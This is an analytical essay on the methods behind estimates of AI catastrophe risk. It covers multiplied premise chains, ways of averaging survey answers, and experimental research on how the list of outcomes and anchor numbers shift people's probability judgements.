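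*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing ways to fail can inflate a total probability as easily as listing required steps can shrink it. Soares and Lifland, however, thought that AI risk really is disjunctive, and that survival requires several things to go right. Choosing between the two structures therefore means making a claim about whether one competent response could stop a takeover or one careless developer could cause it.

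Carlsmith's six premises have a geometric mean of 61%, so the 5% total is almost what the cautious author in the table would get. This may reflect anchoring, but Carlsmith argued for each figure separately, and they range from 40% to 95%. Carlsmith also restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and rewrote both versions as claims that things will go well. All the versions give about a 5% chance of catastrophe, but they are a weak test of framing because Carlsmith chose every set of numbers, already knew the first answer when choosing the later ones, and was trying to be consistent. A better test would randomly assign people to the three-premise or six-premise version.

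*Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, a post by Jeff Kaufman, quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that people estimating conditional probabilities find it hard to update far enough on a stage they have only imagined happening. They know that the probability of a later stage should assume the earlier stages have happened, but they still picture the world as it looks today.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that controlling advanced AI is hard, in which case each of six steps to catastrophe has a 90% probability, and a 50% chance that it is easy, in which case each has a 30% probability. Today, the probability of each step is 60%, and multiplying the six estimates gives 4.7%. But each step that happens is evidence that control is hard, so the probability of each step given the earlier ones rises from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and finally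 90%. The product of these conditional probabilities is 27%. Multiplying the 60% estimates therefore gives an answer that is too low by a factor of nearly six, although each estimate was correct when made today.

### Routes outside the chain

Carlsmith describes the product as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI because catastrophe could also come about in other ways. For example, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or systems that fall short of the APS definition might seek power anyway. At a later workshop on the six premises, researchers found that the premise requiring $1 trillion of damage fit poorly with a quiet takeover through manipulation and economic pressure, which could succeed without causing that much damage.

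Some recent work builds the alternative into the formula. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, use

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

where the second term adds the cases in which the third step fails to happen but doom comes about by another route. If all four probabilities were 60%, the three-step chain alone would give 22% and the full formula 30%. This is an improvement on adding an unexplained correction at the end, though it covers only the extra route that the authors thought of.

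Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, reject a universal formula that multiplies factors such as capability, autonomy and access. For example, people can do great harm by misusing a system with little autonomy, so a low autonomy score should not automatically lower the overall estimate. They treat misalignment, misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure as separate pathways that can interact, and give no probability of extinction. This avoids false precision, but readers cannot tell whether they think the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

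### What the steps are good for

Multiplication itself can still be right, because some events do need several things to happen, and people can also err in the opposite direction. *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* discusses the alleged tendency to neglect multiplication when independent events form a chain. Ten steps with a 90% chance each seem likely to all succeed, but the chance that they do is only 35%. In a discussion of the *draft report on existential risk from power seeking ai*, Carlsmith replied to critics that not splitting a claim into steps can hide how many conditions it contains. A direct estimate doesn't list the steps, but the person making it may still have them in mind and handle them less carefully.

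The stronger defence is that a chain shows where people disagree. Without it, nobody would know that the superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the early premises. Two of the reviewers, David Wallace and Ben Garfinkel, also reached low totals (2% and 0.4%) for different reasons. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that APS systems would arrive by 2070 but a 75% chance of disempowerment once they had done serious damage, while Garfinkel gave 30% to each. New evidence of rapid AI progress should therefore change Wallace's estimate much more than Garfinkel's, which the totals alone would not show.

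This use of the premises works even if the product of their probabilities is inaccurate, but only if everyone interprets the premises the same way. Carlsmith warned that they were too imprecise for proper forecasting, and one anonymous reviewer gave the last premise a probability far below 0.1%, possibly after misreading it.

### How "'Dissolving' AI Risk" reached 1.6%

The 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk* used the same structure to argue that the risk is probably lower than most people in the field believe. Its author, a health economist writing under a pseudonym, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions adapted Carlsmith's premises but dropped the 2070 deadline and separated deliberate misuse from loss of control, so the results are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5%.

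The essay pooled the answers to each question. A computer drew one answer at random from each pool and multiplied them to create a synthetic forecast, then repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were at 50% or more. The headline figure of 1.6% is an average of all 5,000.

Many forecasts are low because a high draw can't make up for a low one. After four steps at 60%, a single step at 10% brings the product down to 1.3%. Even if the next draw is 100%, the product stays at 1.3%. The essay's method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has seen no signs of alien civilisations, another problem in which people multiply many uncertain factors.

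Readers objected mainly to the averaging. The essay used the *geometric mean of odds*, which converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 30%, the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 15%, but the geometric mean of odds gives 2%. Many forecasters favour this method for pooling different people's opinions, and the author defended it on those grounds, while adding that the spread of forecasts mattered more than any single average. But the essay also described its forecasts as worlds that humanity might be living in, and under that reading the correct figure is the ordinary average, 9.65%.

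Drawing each step's probability from a different person causes another problem, because it separates answers that form a single view. Suppose one expert gives 10% to all six steps and another gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer picks one of the two experts at random for each step, 57 of the 64 possible combinations give a total below 1%, and all but one of those 57 match neither expert's view.

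The author tested this by multiplying each respondent's own answers instead. The table shows how much the choice of method matters with a single survey:

| Way of combining the survey answers | Result |
|---|---|
| Mix respondents' steps, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
| Keep each respondent's steps together, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix respondents' steps, then take the ordinary average | 9.65% |
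| Keep each respondent's steps together, then take the ordinary average | 17.3% |
| Average each step across respondents by the geometric mean of odds, then multiply once | 18.7% |

Some respondents skipped questions, so the rows are not perfectly comparable, but missing answers are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference. Dropping the top and bottom tenth of answers to each question also raised the estimate from 1.6% to about 7%. The essay was right that point estimates hide a very uneven spread of opinion. But its 1.6% estimate comes largely from the averaging method and is poor evidence that the risk is lower than people thought.

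### Weighing the chain against outside evidence

Modelling Transformative AI Risk, a research project, later rebuilt Carlsmith's argument as an interactive model and found the same effect. As the modellers added uncertainty to each premise, the median total fell from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moved. For two uncertain quantities x and y, the mean of the product is

E[xy] = E[x]E[y] + cov(x, y)

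where the covariance, cov(x, y), measures how far they rise and fall together. If they are independent, the covariance is zero, and extra uncertainty leaves the mean of the product unchanged as long as the mean of each quantity stays the same. The mean is what matters for the probability of catastrophe, so the apparent fall in risk was an illusion. With aliens the fall in the median is meaningful, because the question there is how likely it is that the number of civilisations is below one. Listing safeguards instead of steps reverses the illusion, and more uncertainty then seems to make catastrophe more likely.

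Users of the model can enter their own six probabilities or choose those of Carlsmith's reviewers. They can then weigh the result, the *inside view*, against an *outside view* based on how similar claims have fared. The considerations include the record of earlier predictions of human extinction, the accuracy of futurists, and the tendency of forecasters to overrate new technologies. Another consideration, which supports concern, is that humans displaced other species after becoming more intelligent than them.

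This addresses a weakness of chains, since someone can find no fault with any premise and still distrust long speculative arguments in general. But the result then depends on the weights. In a simple weighted average, an inside estimate of 5% and an outside estimate of 1% become 4% if the inside view counts three times as much, and 3% if the two count equally. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of AI catastrophe. There is no standard method for choosing these weights either. Participants in the workshop on the six premises recommended equal weights, which would have given the outside view more influence than the model's default setting did. A user who leaves the sliders at their default positions accepts the modellers' choice of weights, probably without noticing.

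## Experiments on how the list of outcomes changes probabilities

Nearly all of Carlsmith's reviewers worked through the same six premises, so nobody knows what they would have answered with a different list. Psychologists have studied how different lists affect probability estimates since the 1970s, though mostly with questions about cars, weather and share prices. They ask two groups about the same event, divide the possible outcomes differently for each group, and compare the probabilities. They usually find *partition dependence*, meaning that the probability people give to an outcome depends on how the other outcomes are grouped or split.

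### Missing branches and extra rows

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) gave novices and experts a fault tree, a diagram that breaks down a failure into its possible causes, and asked how probable each cause was. For a car that won't start, the branches included a dead battery and the ignition system, with a final branch for all other causes. Other participants got a tree without some of the named branches. The final branch now covered the missing causes, so its probability should have risen by the full amount assigned to them. According to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Experimental Business Research*, it rose by only part of that amount, and the remaining named branches absorbed the rest. A risk table with a row for "other outcomes" could likewise lead people to assign some of the probability of omitted outcomes to the listed ones.

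Fischhoff and his colleagues attributed this to memory, since people find it harder to think of causes that nobody has mentioned. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that memory cannot fully explain it. In one of their tests, people judged the chance that a school other than Wharton would top the next *Business Week* ranking of business schools. Naming the obvious rivals on a single line (Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg, Stanford or another school) did not raise the probability, but giving each rival its own line did. Both versions reminded people of the same schools, so the extra lines must have raised the probability.

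Tversky and Koehler had earlier proposed a more general theory. In *Support Theory* (1994), people judge descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a degree of support, s, and its probability is its share of the total:

P(A) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B) + s(C) + …]

Support theory assumes that splitting a description into parts usually increases its total support. Suppose "AI systems escape human control" has a support of 1 and "AI systems stay under control" has a support of 4. Escape then has a probability of 1/5, or 20%. If an author replaces the second description with three more specific futures, each with a support of 2, the probability of escape falls to 1/7, or 14%. Splitting the escape description instead would raise its probability. Tversky and Koehler's experiments confirmed both effects.

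They also found that the probabilities people give for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but that those they give for more than two outcomes do not. Suleymanov (2025), in *Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting*, cites an early experiment in which the total tended to exceed 100% unless the instructions ruled this out. People probably compare each outcome with its own opposite and forget about the rest of the list. This would explain why the midpoints in the Longterm Wiki's overview add up to 132.5% about as well as overlap between the scenarios would. Requiring a total of 100% would remove the excess, but the list would still influence the estimates.

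Adding detail to the description of a single outcome can sometimes affect people's judgments too. Suleymanov mentions a study in which many people would pay more for insurance that covered hospital stays due to any disease or accident than for insurance that covered them for any reason, although the second policy includes everything in the first. The Wharton question may have shown no such effect because people could easily think of Harvard themselves. Still, adding rows to a table seems to change its probabilities more reliably than adding detail to a row.

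### The hottest day of the week

The wording of a question can change people's estimates by implying a list of outcomes, even when no list is shown. In *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day next week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but the first wording suggests two possibilities, yes or no, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Among University of Chicago undergraduates, the median answer was 30% for the first wording and 15% for the second, which is close to 1/7.

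To test whether the seven-day wording just makes people cautious, Fox and Rottenstreich asked for the probability that the warmest day would be a weekday. Five of the seven days are weekdays, so the seven-day wording suggests a higher number, 71%, than the yes-or-no wording does. As expected, the seven-day wording produced the higher average this time, 72% compared with 61% for the yes-or-no wording.

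Two more experiments used situations closer to real decisions. In one, participants learned that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, read part of a recommendation letter for an applicant called K.T., and judged K.T.'s chances. In the other, participants chose between a guaranteed $10 and a bet that paid $50 if a named company's share price rose more than any other in the Dow Jones index of 30 companies.

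*Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated most of these experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. None of the original samples had more than 144 people. Each pair of figures below gives the result for the yes-or-no wording first, then the result for the wording that suggests a longer list. All figures are medians, except in the last row.

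| Question | Equal shares | Answers in 2003 | Answers in the replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day | 50%, 14% | 30%, 15% | 24%, 15% |
| A named team wins a lacrosse scoring title | 50%, 14% (10% in 2003) | not reported separately | 20%, 15% |
| A named share rises most out of 30 | 50%, 3% | not reported separately | 10%, 5% |
| The warmest day is a weekday | 50%, 71% | 69%, 71% | 60%, 71% |
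| K.T. gets a job offer | 50%, 10% | 40%, 23% | 70%, 50% |
| People who chose the $50 bet | 50%, 3% | 23%, 11% | 21%, 24% |

The effect appeared again for the weather, lacrosse and job questions, but it was mostly smaller. For the weather question, the gap between the average answers was a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the answers spread). Ding and Feldman put the 2003 gap at roughly half a standard deviation, but could estimate it only for the weather, lacrosse and share-price questions combined. Only one of the two main statistical tests supported the lacrosse result.

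Neither question about shares showed the predicted effect. The medians for the probability question differed in the expected direction, but the averages were nearly the same, at 20% and 18%, and the difference could easily have been chance. The bet was slightly more popular with the wording that should have made it less attractive. Ding and Feldman cautiously suggest that financial judgements may work differently. Their data also fit a simpler explanation. Many people had probably counted the companies themselves, since about 41% gave an answer within five points of 1/30 whichever wording they saw. For the bet, the payment also differed, because some of the 2003 participants received real money according to their choices and nobody in the replication did.

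Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful because three of the four studies worked. FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. Both descriptions are fair. The wording of a question can clearly change the probabilities people write down, though by less than the original experiments suggested. The evidence that it changes their decisions is much weaker, because the original result for the bet was only just significant and did not replicate with four times as many people.

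### What experts do differently

Fox and Clemen asked members of the Decision Analysis Society how many members the society would have in five years. The respondents were academics and practitioners in a field whose methods include asking people for probabilities. One group assigned probabilities to five ranges, one of which was above 1,000 members. The other group also had five ranges, but four were above 1,000. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second. These answers were far from an equal split across the ranges, which would have given 20% and 80%, but the second group's median was still more than double the first's.

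Knowing the subject helps more, but a large effect remains. Fox and Clemen asked business students, who had some training in probability, where two stock market indices would end the year. The median student rated their own knowledge of the Jakarta index at 0 out of 10 and of the American NASDAQ index at 7. For Jakarta, the median probability of finishing at 4,000 or below was 25% when this outcome had one row out of four and 75% when it had three, exactly what dividing the probability equally among the rows would give. For NASDAQ, the same change raised the probability from 25% to 50%, half the increase seen for Jakarta.

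Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe research in which participants watched objects flash on a screen in four shapes and two colours, then estimated how often each shape and colour had appeared. Their estimates leaned towards an even split, which was 1/4 for each shape and 1/2 for each colour. Participants who saw the objects more often and for longer showed this bias much less, though it did not disappear. Suleymanov lists studies that found partition dependence among professional forecasters, lawyers, options traders, doctors, restaurant managers and car mechanics.

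AI researchers know far more about AI than the students knew about the Jakarta stock market, so their estimates should be pulled less toward equal probabilities for each outcome. But the participants who watched the shapes learned by seeing the outcomes repeatedly, which nobody can do with AI catastrophes. Expertise in AI probably helps more with questions such as how fast the systems will improve than with how the world will end up.

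The effect also appears when people divide money, which is relevant to surveys like MIT FutureTech's, where experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm. Benartzi and Thaler (2001) looked at 170 retirement savings plans. On average, 62% of the funds on offer invested in shares, and savers had put nearly 62% of their money in shares. Employers may have chosen funds that suited their staff, so this match is weak evidence that the list of funds influenced savers. The paper also reports experiments in which university employees divided hypothetical savings. When they chose between shares and bonds, they put 54% in shares. When a mixed fund replaced the bonds, they still split their money roughly in half, which put 73% in shares because the mixed fund also held some.

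Splitting a category can also change how important it seems. Business students rating possible jobs gave job security a weight of 30%. A second group, who rated the stability of the firm and their personal security separately, gave these two parts weights of 20% and 24%, a total of 44%. A risk score that combines several criteria could similarly give too much weight to a criterion that is split into more parts than the others.

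### Measuring the pull of equal shares

A simple formula captures most of these results. If a list has n outcomes and the evidence supports a probability of s for one of them, the reported probability is

P = λ/n + (1 − λ)s

where λ is the strength of the pull towards equal shares. At λ = 0, people report what the evidence supports, and at λ = 1 they ignore it and report 1/n. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, use a mixture of this kind to correct experts' answers, with extra terms for the pull of their earlier answers. Prava and colleagues found that anchoring persisted even in a carefully designed questionnaire.

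If the evidence supports a probability of 5% for a hypothetical catastrophe and λ is 0.4, its reported probability in a list of two outcomes is 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%, or 23%. With the same evidence and the same analyst, it is 11% in a list of five and 7% in a list of ten. Splitting the catastrophe into several rows can also raise its total probability. If the five-row list is changed to split the catastrophe into three kinds, with the other four rows left alone, the catastrophe takes up three of the seven rows and its total probability rises from 11% to 20%.

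The experiments give some idea of how large λ really is. When the same event takes up a different share of two lists, subtracting one answer from the other cancels out s and leaves

λ = (difference between the answers) / (difference between the equal shares)

| Event and respondents | Equal shares | Median answers | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below, business students | 25%, 75% | 25%, 75% | 1.0 |
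| NASDAQ at 4,000 or below, the same students | 25%, 75% | 25%, 50% | 0.5 |
| Sunday hottest, Chicago undergraduates | 14%, 50% | 15%, 30% | 0.4 |
| Sunday hottest, the replication | 14%, 50% | 15%, 24% | 0.25 |
| Society has over 1,000 members, decision analysts | 20%, 80% | 12%, 27% | 0.25 |

These figures are rough because they come from comparing medians from separate groups and assuming that λ is the same for both lists. They suggest that 0.4 is realistic for people with modest knowledge and perhaps too high for experts.

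Even a λ of 0.25 would matter in MIT FutureTech's survey. With five levels of harm, an expert whose evidence supported 6.7 points for catastrophic harm would write 10, the threshold Axios used in its report. At λ = 0.4, evidence supporting 3.3 points would be enough to produce a 10. Nobody has measured λ for these experts, and it may well be lower, but some of the 18 risks that reached the threshold could have done so because of the form.

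Carlsmith's premises are partitioned differently, since each is a yes-or-no question with an equal share of 50%. Suppose the evidence supports 95% for each of six premises, so their product should be 74%. At λ = 0.4, the analyst reports 77% for each, and the product falls to 21%. This could be one reason analysts are reluctant to write down high probabilities, a reluctance that critics of long chains complain about. When the evidence makes the premises unlikely, the pull toward 50% raises the product instead. The condition attached to each premise may also distort the estimates. Fox and Levav found that people often judge a conditional probability by dividing the possibilities into cases, crossing out those the condition excludes and counting the rest, so their answers depend on how the question groups the cases.

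### A stable belief and a noncommittal report

Fox and Clemen's explanation is that people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Suleymanov proposes instead that people have a stable belief that does not depend on the list, but prefer not to commit themselves when they report it. A more even set of probabilities commits them less to any particular outcome. Entropy, the standard measure of evenness, is highest when every outcome has the same probability.

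In the model, a person chooses the report that minimises

w × D(report, belief) − (1 − w) × H(report)

where D measures how far the report departs from the belief (it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence), H is the entropy of the report, and w is the weight on accuracy. Suleymanov calls this weight λ, but it runs the opposite way to the λ above, with 1 meaning a fully accurate report. The solution is to raise each believed probability to the power w and divide by the total:

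reported P(A) = belief(A)ʷ / sum of belief(X)ʷ over every outcome X in the list

If w is below 1, the formula raises small probabilities relative to large ones. Splitting the other outcomes adds terms to the sum and lowers the reported probability of A, as in the experiments. The formula is a special case of support theory in which support equals belief raised to the power w. Suleymanov also shows that wanting more entropy is mathematically the same as wanting to be closer to equal shares, so the two accounts can imply the same direction for every effect but describe different mental processes.

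For rare events, however, the two formulas give effects of very different sizes. The table below compares the mixture, at λ = 0.4, with the power formula, at a weight of 0.69 that Suleymanov estimated from an experiment, assuming that the other outcomes share the remaining probability equally.

| Belief | Outcomes in the list | Mixture | Power formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 23% | 12% |
| 5% | 5 | 11% | 8% |
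| 5% | 10 | 7% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 20% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 8% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 4% | 0.4% |

Under the mixture, nobody can report a probability below λ/n, which looks wrong for people with firm views. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow. In a yes-or-no question, the mixture allows an answer that low only if λ is below 0.2%. Either the pull is close to zero for some questions, or it multiplies small probabilities instead of adding a fixed amount to them. If it multiplies them, a template could still make a one-in-a-thousand risk look several times larger, but would not turn it into a one-in-five risk.

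Suleymanov's data come from an experiment on ten tosses of a fair coin, where the correct probabilities are known. Participants gave probabilities for the number of heads using several lists, including one with all 11 possible results, one with five groups and one with three. The best-fitting weight was 0.69 among 308 Berkeley students and 0.23 among 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh, which means that the customers mostly divided the probability close to equally among the listed outcomes.

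A single weight did not fit every list. With the list of three (up to four heads, exactly five, six or more), the students gave each outcome about a third, although the true probability of exactly five heads is 25%. With the list of five groups, the true probabilities matched the students' answers better than the model did. Suleymanov therefore lets the weight vary between lists, arguing that people are more confident about some comparisons than others. The best-fitting weights range from 0.05 for the list of three to 2.17 for the list of five, where the students' answers were more extreme than the true probabilities instead of more even. The improved fit is weak evidence for the model, since a weight that can change with every list will fit most results. Letting the weight vary also makes the model less useful for predicting the effect of a new template.

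The account is attractive because, if analysts have a stable belief and just report it cautiously, a researcher could use their answers to several lists to work out what they really think. If the list shapes the belief itself, there is no stable belief to work out. Bets should help to decide between the accounts, because a wish to sound noncommittal is a poor reason to take a bad bet. In the 2003 result, the wording changed people's bets, which favoured a change in belief. The replication removed most of that support without providing evidence for cautious reporting.

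### Ranges

Asking for a probability range lets people who know little say so by giving a wide one, but it doesn't necessarily remove the effect of the partition. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* (2009) reports two studies in which people without special training gave a lower and an upper probability, and both depended on the partition.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the evidence supports a range of 2–10%. Applying the mixture formula with λ = 0.4 to both ends gives a reported range of 21–26% for a list of two outcomes and 5–10% for a list of ten. These ranges do not overlap, and both are narrower than the evidence justifies, so a reader would have no warning that either depended on the list.

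The studies also found that when the wording suggested a partition other than the correct one, some people widened their ranges to cover both. Someone torn between 1/7 and 1/2 for the hottest day could write 14–50%, which reflects their uncertainty well. But this works only if people are free to choose the width. Seven of the eight ranges in the Longterm Wiki's chain for a pause are exactly 20 points wide, which is too narrow to cover both 14% and 50%.

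### When a list is evidence

Some of this behaviour may be reasonable. Respondents can assume that whoever wrote a list knew something about the subject and chose the categories accordingly. If a questionnaire about a society's future membership has four ranges below 1,000 and one above it, a respondent could infer that a figure below 1,000 is likely. Similarly, listing "AI systems escape human control" as one of four scenarios suggests that someone took the possibility seriously, so respondents who trust the author should raise their estimate of its probability somewhat.

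This objection has some force against the study of decision analysts, but much less against the one on stock indices. In the stock index study, each student had two sets of ranges and wrote the name of an index above each. Whether the last digit of their telephone number was odd or even determined which index went with which set. The students could see that the ranges had nothing to do with the index, and the effect was still very large. Fox and Clemen conclude that guesses about what the researchers had in mind cannot fully explain partition dependence. The Wharton question supports this conclusion, because both versions named the same schools.

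For AI risk tables, the objection depends on who chose the list and why. If specialists spent months choosing the scenarios, the list reflects some of their knowledge, and an outsider may be right to rely on it. But the Longterm Wiki's guide for analytical models requires at least four rows in every table, whatever the subject, so a writer, human or machine, who follows that rule and gives each of four scenarios a probability of about 25% has learned nothing about AI from the number of rows.

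## Experiments on starting numbers and ranges

A template also contains numbers, such as example figures and a usual width for ranges. The best-known experiment on how such numbers affect estimates appears in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). An experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

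An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. High school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and their median answer was 2,250. Others saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the students multiplied the first few numbers and then raised the result too little.

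The same habit makes people overestimate the probability of a long chain of events, because each step lowers the product. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red (a 48% chance) than on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They also preferred the half-red bag to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance), so both times they chose the less likely event. An analyst who judges a six-step route to catastrophe by intuition could therefore overestimate its probability, and one who judges six independent safeguards could underestimate the chance that at least one fails.

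### How far an anchor moves an estimate

To measure anchoring on a common scale, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, first had a group of students estimate a set of quantities without anchors. They took the 15th and 85th percentiles of those answers as the low and high anchors for other students. This made the anchors low or high without being absurd, since some students had given even more extreme answers unprompted. Their *anchoring index* is

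index = (median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36.

Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions in 36 samples totaling 6,344 participants. All four questions showed anchoring in every sample. An online review, *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, compiled the average answers from the raw data. The last column below shows the index calculated from those averages.

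| Quantity | Anchors | Average answers | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of Mount Everest, in feet | 2,000 and 45,500 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 0.52 |
| Babies born per day in the United States | 100 and 50,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 0.47 |
| Population of Chicago | 200,000 and 5 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 0.41 |
| Miles from San Francisco to New York | 1,500 and 6,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 0.25 |

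These figures overstate the bias. Klein and colleagues told one group that Chicago had more than 200,000 people and the other that it had fewer than 5 million, rather than asking whether the population was above or below those numbers. Both statements are true, and a sensible person who knew little about Chicago would use them.

If the anchoring index for a scenario probability were between 0.25 and 0.36, raising the example figure in a style guide from 15% to 35% would raise a human author's estimate by five to seven percentage points. That would matter for a scenario with a headline range of 5–15%, but the estimate is a guess based on trivia questions. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* (2026), a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, reports an average gap of 0.825 standard deviations between high-anchor and low-anchor groups. The gap remains large after corrections for unpublished null results.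 But more than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies, so the average is a poor guide to how strongly any particular form would anchor estimates.

### Numbers that people merely see

Anchors have much less effect when people have no reason to think about them. Critcher and Gilovich (2008) reported that people would pay more for a meal at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and colleagues (2020), in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?*, found no significant effect of this kind in three studies, although ordinary anchors had robust effects. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated another of the 2008 experiments, on sales estimates. According to FORRT's *Incidental environmental anchors*, the effect was 0.30 standard deviations in the original experiment and 0.04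 in the repeat, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen reported in 2006 that even weaker anchors, numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice, could shift probability estimates made under time pressure. That result also failed to replicate in two later studies, both large and preregistered (with the analysis fixed in advance).

A story in the comments under the online review seems to contradict these results. About a dozen people at a forecasting workshop, who could use the internet, estimated the probability of a future event. Each person's sheet had a number in the top corner, roughly 50 for half the group and 2 for the others, and the commenter recalls that the average estimates differed by about a factor of ten. This is one of the few reports about forecasting a real event. But it is one person's memory of two groups of about six, and a single high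 answer could have produced most of the gap, so the replications deserve far more weight.

Experiments with numbers that people consider but know to be random have had mixed results. In a 2003 experiment by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 55 business students said whether they would buy products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and students with higher digits then offered to pay more. A Swedish replication found a similar effect. Two other replications used dice rolled in front of the participants and found no effect, though these participants were selling the goods instead of buying them. *Anchoring in economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2021) combined 53 studies of how people value goods and found a moderate effect, smaller than early studies had reported.

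A page number or the year in a scenario's title is therefore unlikely to change an assessment much. An example probability is a more serious risk because it is on the same scale as the estimate, often concerns a similar event, and appears in instructions that the author has to read. Unlike in the wheel of fortune experiment, though, nobody asks the author whether the true probability is above or below the example.

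### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as *insufficient adjustment*, in which people start from the anchor, move towards values that seem more reasonable, and stop too early. In a later version by Epley and Gilovich, people stop at the first plausible value they reach. Suppose an author would find anything from 5% to 30% plausible for a deliberate slowdown. The author would stop at 30% if the example were 45%, and at 5% if it were 1%. More knowledge narrows the plausible range, so it should weaken the anchor's effect.

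If people stop adjusting too early, less time should mean more anchoring. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four studies with 898 participants. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after hints based on half or twice the true length. Those with high anchors gave answers about 1,570 kilometres longer than those with low anchors, but a two-minute limit did not significantly increase the effect. Participants with the limit finished in about half the time but did not report feeling more hurried, so this study alone is a weak test. The other three studies also found no effect of time. These results count against slow, step-by-step adjustment, though people could adjust within the first second or two, before any of these limits mattered.

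The main rival explanation was selective recall. Someone who considers whether a probability could be as high as 60% may think of facts that would make it high, and still have those facts in mind when they write an estimate. A template could then change an author's arguments along with the number, so writing out the arguments would not protect against anchoring. Harris and colleagues (2019) looked for selective recall in five experiments and found no evidence of it. It could still happen in a long written assessment, where authors have days to collect supporting facts, but that would be closer to ordinary one-sided research than to the effect in these experiments.

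A further theory, scale distortion, holds that the anchor changes how large other numbers seem but not what the person believes. After considering 60%, an author may feel that 20% is very small and write 30% for something "fairly unlikely". The distortion should fade as the author makes other judgements on the same scale, so an example figure would affect the top row of a scenario table more than the bottom one. Anchors from a different dimension, such as a weight before a question about a price, have weaker effects or none. This fits the theory, but it could also happen because people ignore irrelevant numbers.

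The remaining explanation is that anchoring is reasonable inference, since people may learn from the numbers in a question just as they may learn from a list of outcomes. The online review gives the example of aliens who ask whether they built their spaceship's engine more or less than 40 million years ago. Anyone would reasonably guess a number near 40 million. The results in the table above also fit this explanation, since the anchors moved guesses about daily births much more than guesses about the distance between two famous cities, which people know more about.

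But inference cannot fully explain anchoring. In an experiment by Chapman and Johnson that used social security numbers as anchors, about 34% of participants said the numbers were informative, and the anchors affected them only a quarter as much as they affected the other participants.

*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* compared these explanations in one preregistered project with 1,968 participants. Less informative anchors had less effect, extreme anchors had more, and people who felt they knew the subject were less affected. These results fit adjustment, and an explanation based on random noise in judgements, better than selective recall. Reasonable inference fits the finding about informative anchors, but it fits the finding about extreme ones less well, because a sensible person should usually trust extreme anchors less. Most likely, several processes contribute, and their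 shares probably vary with the question.

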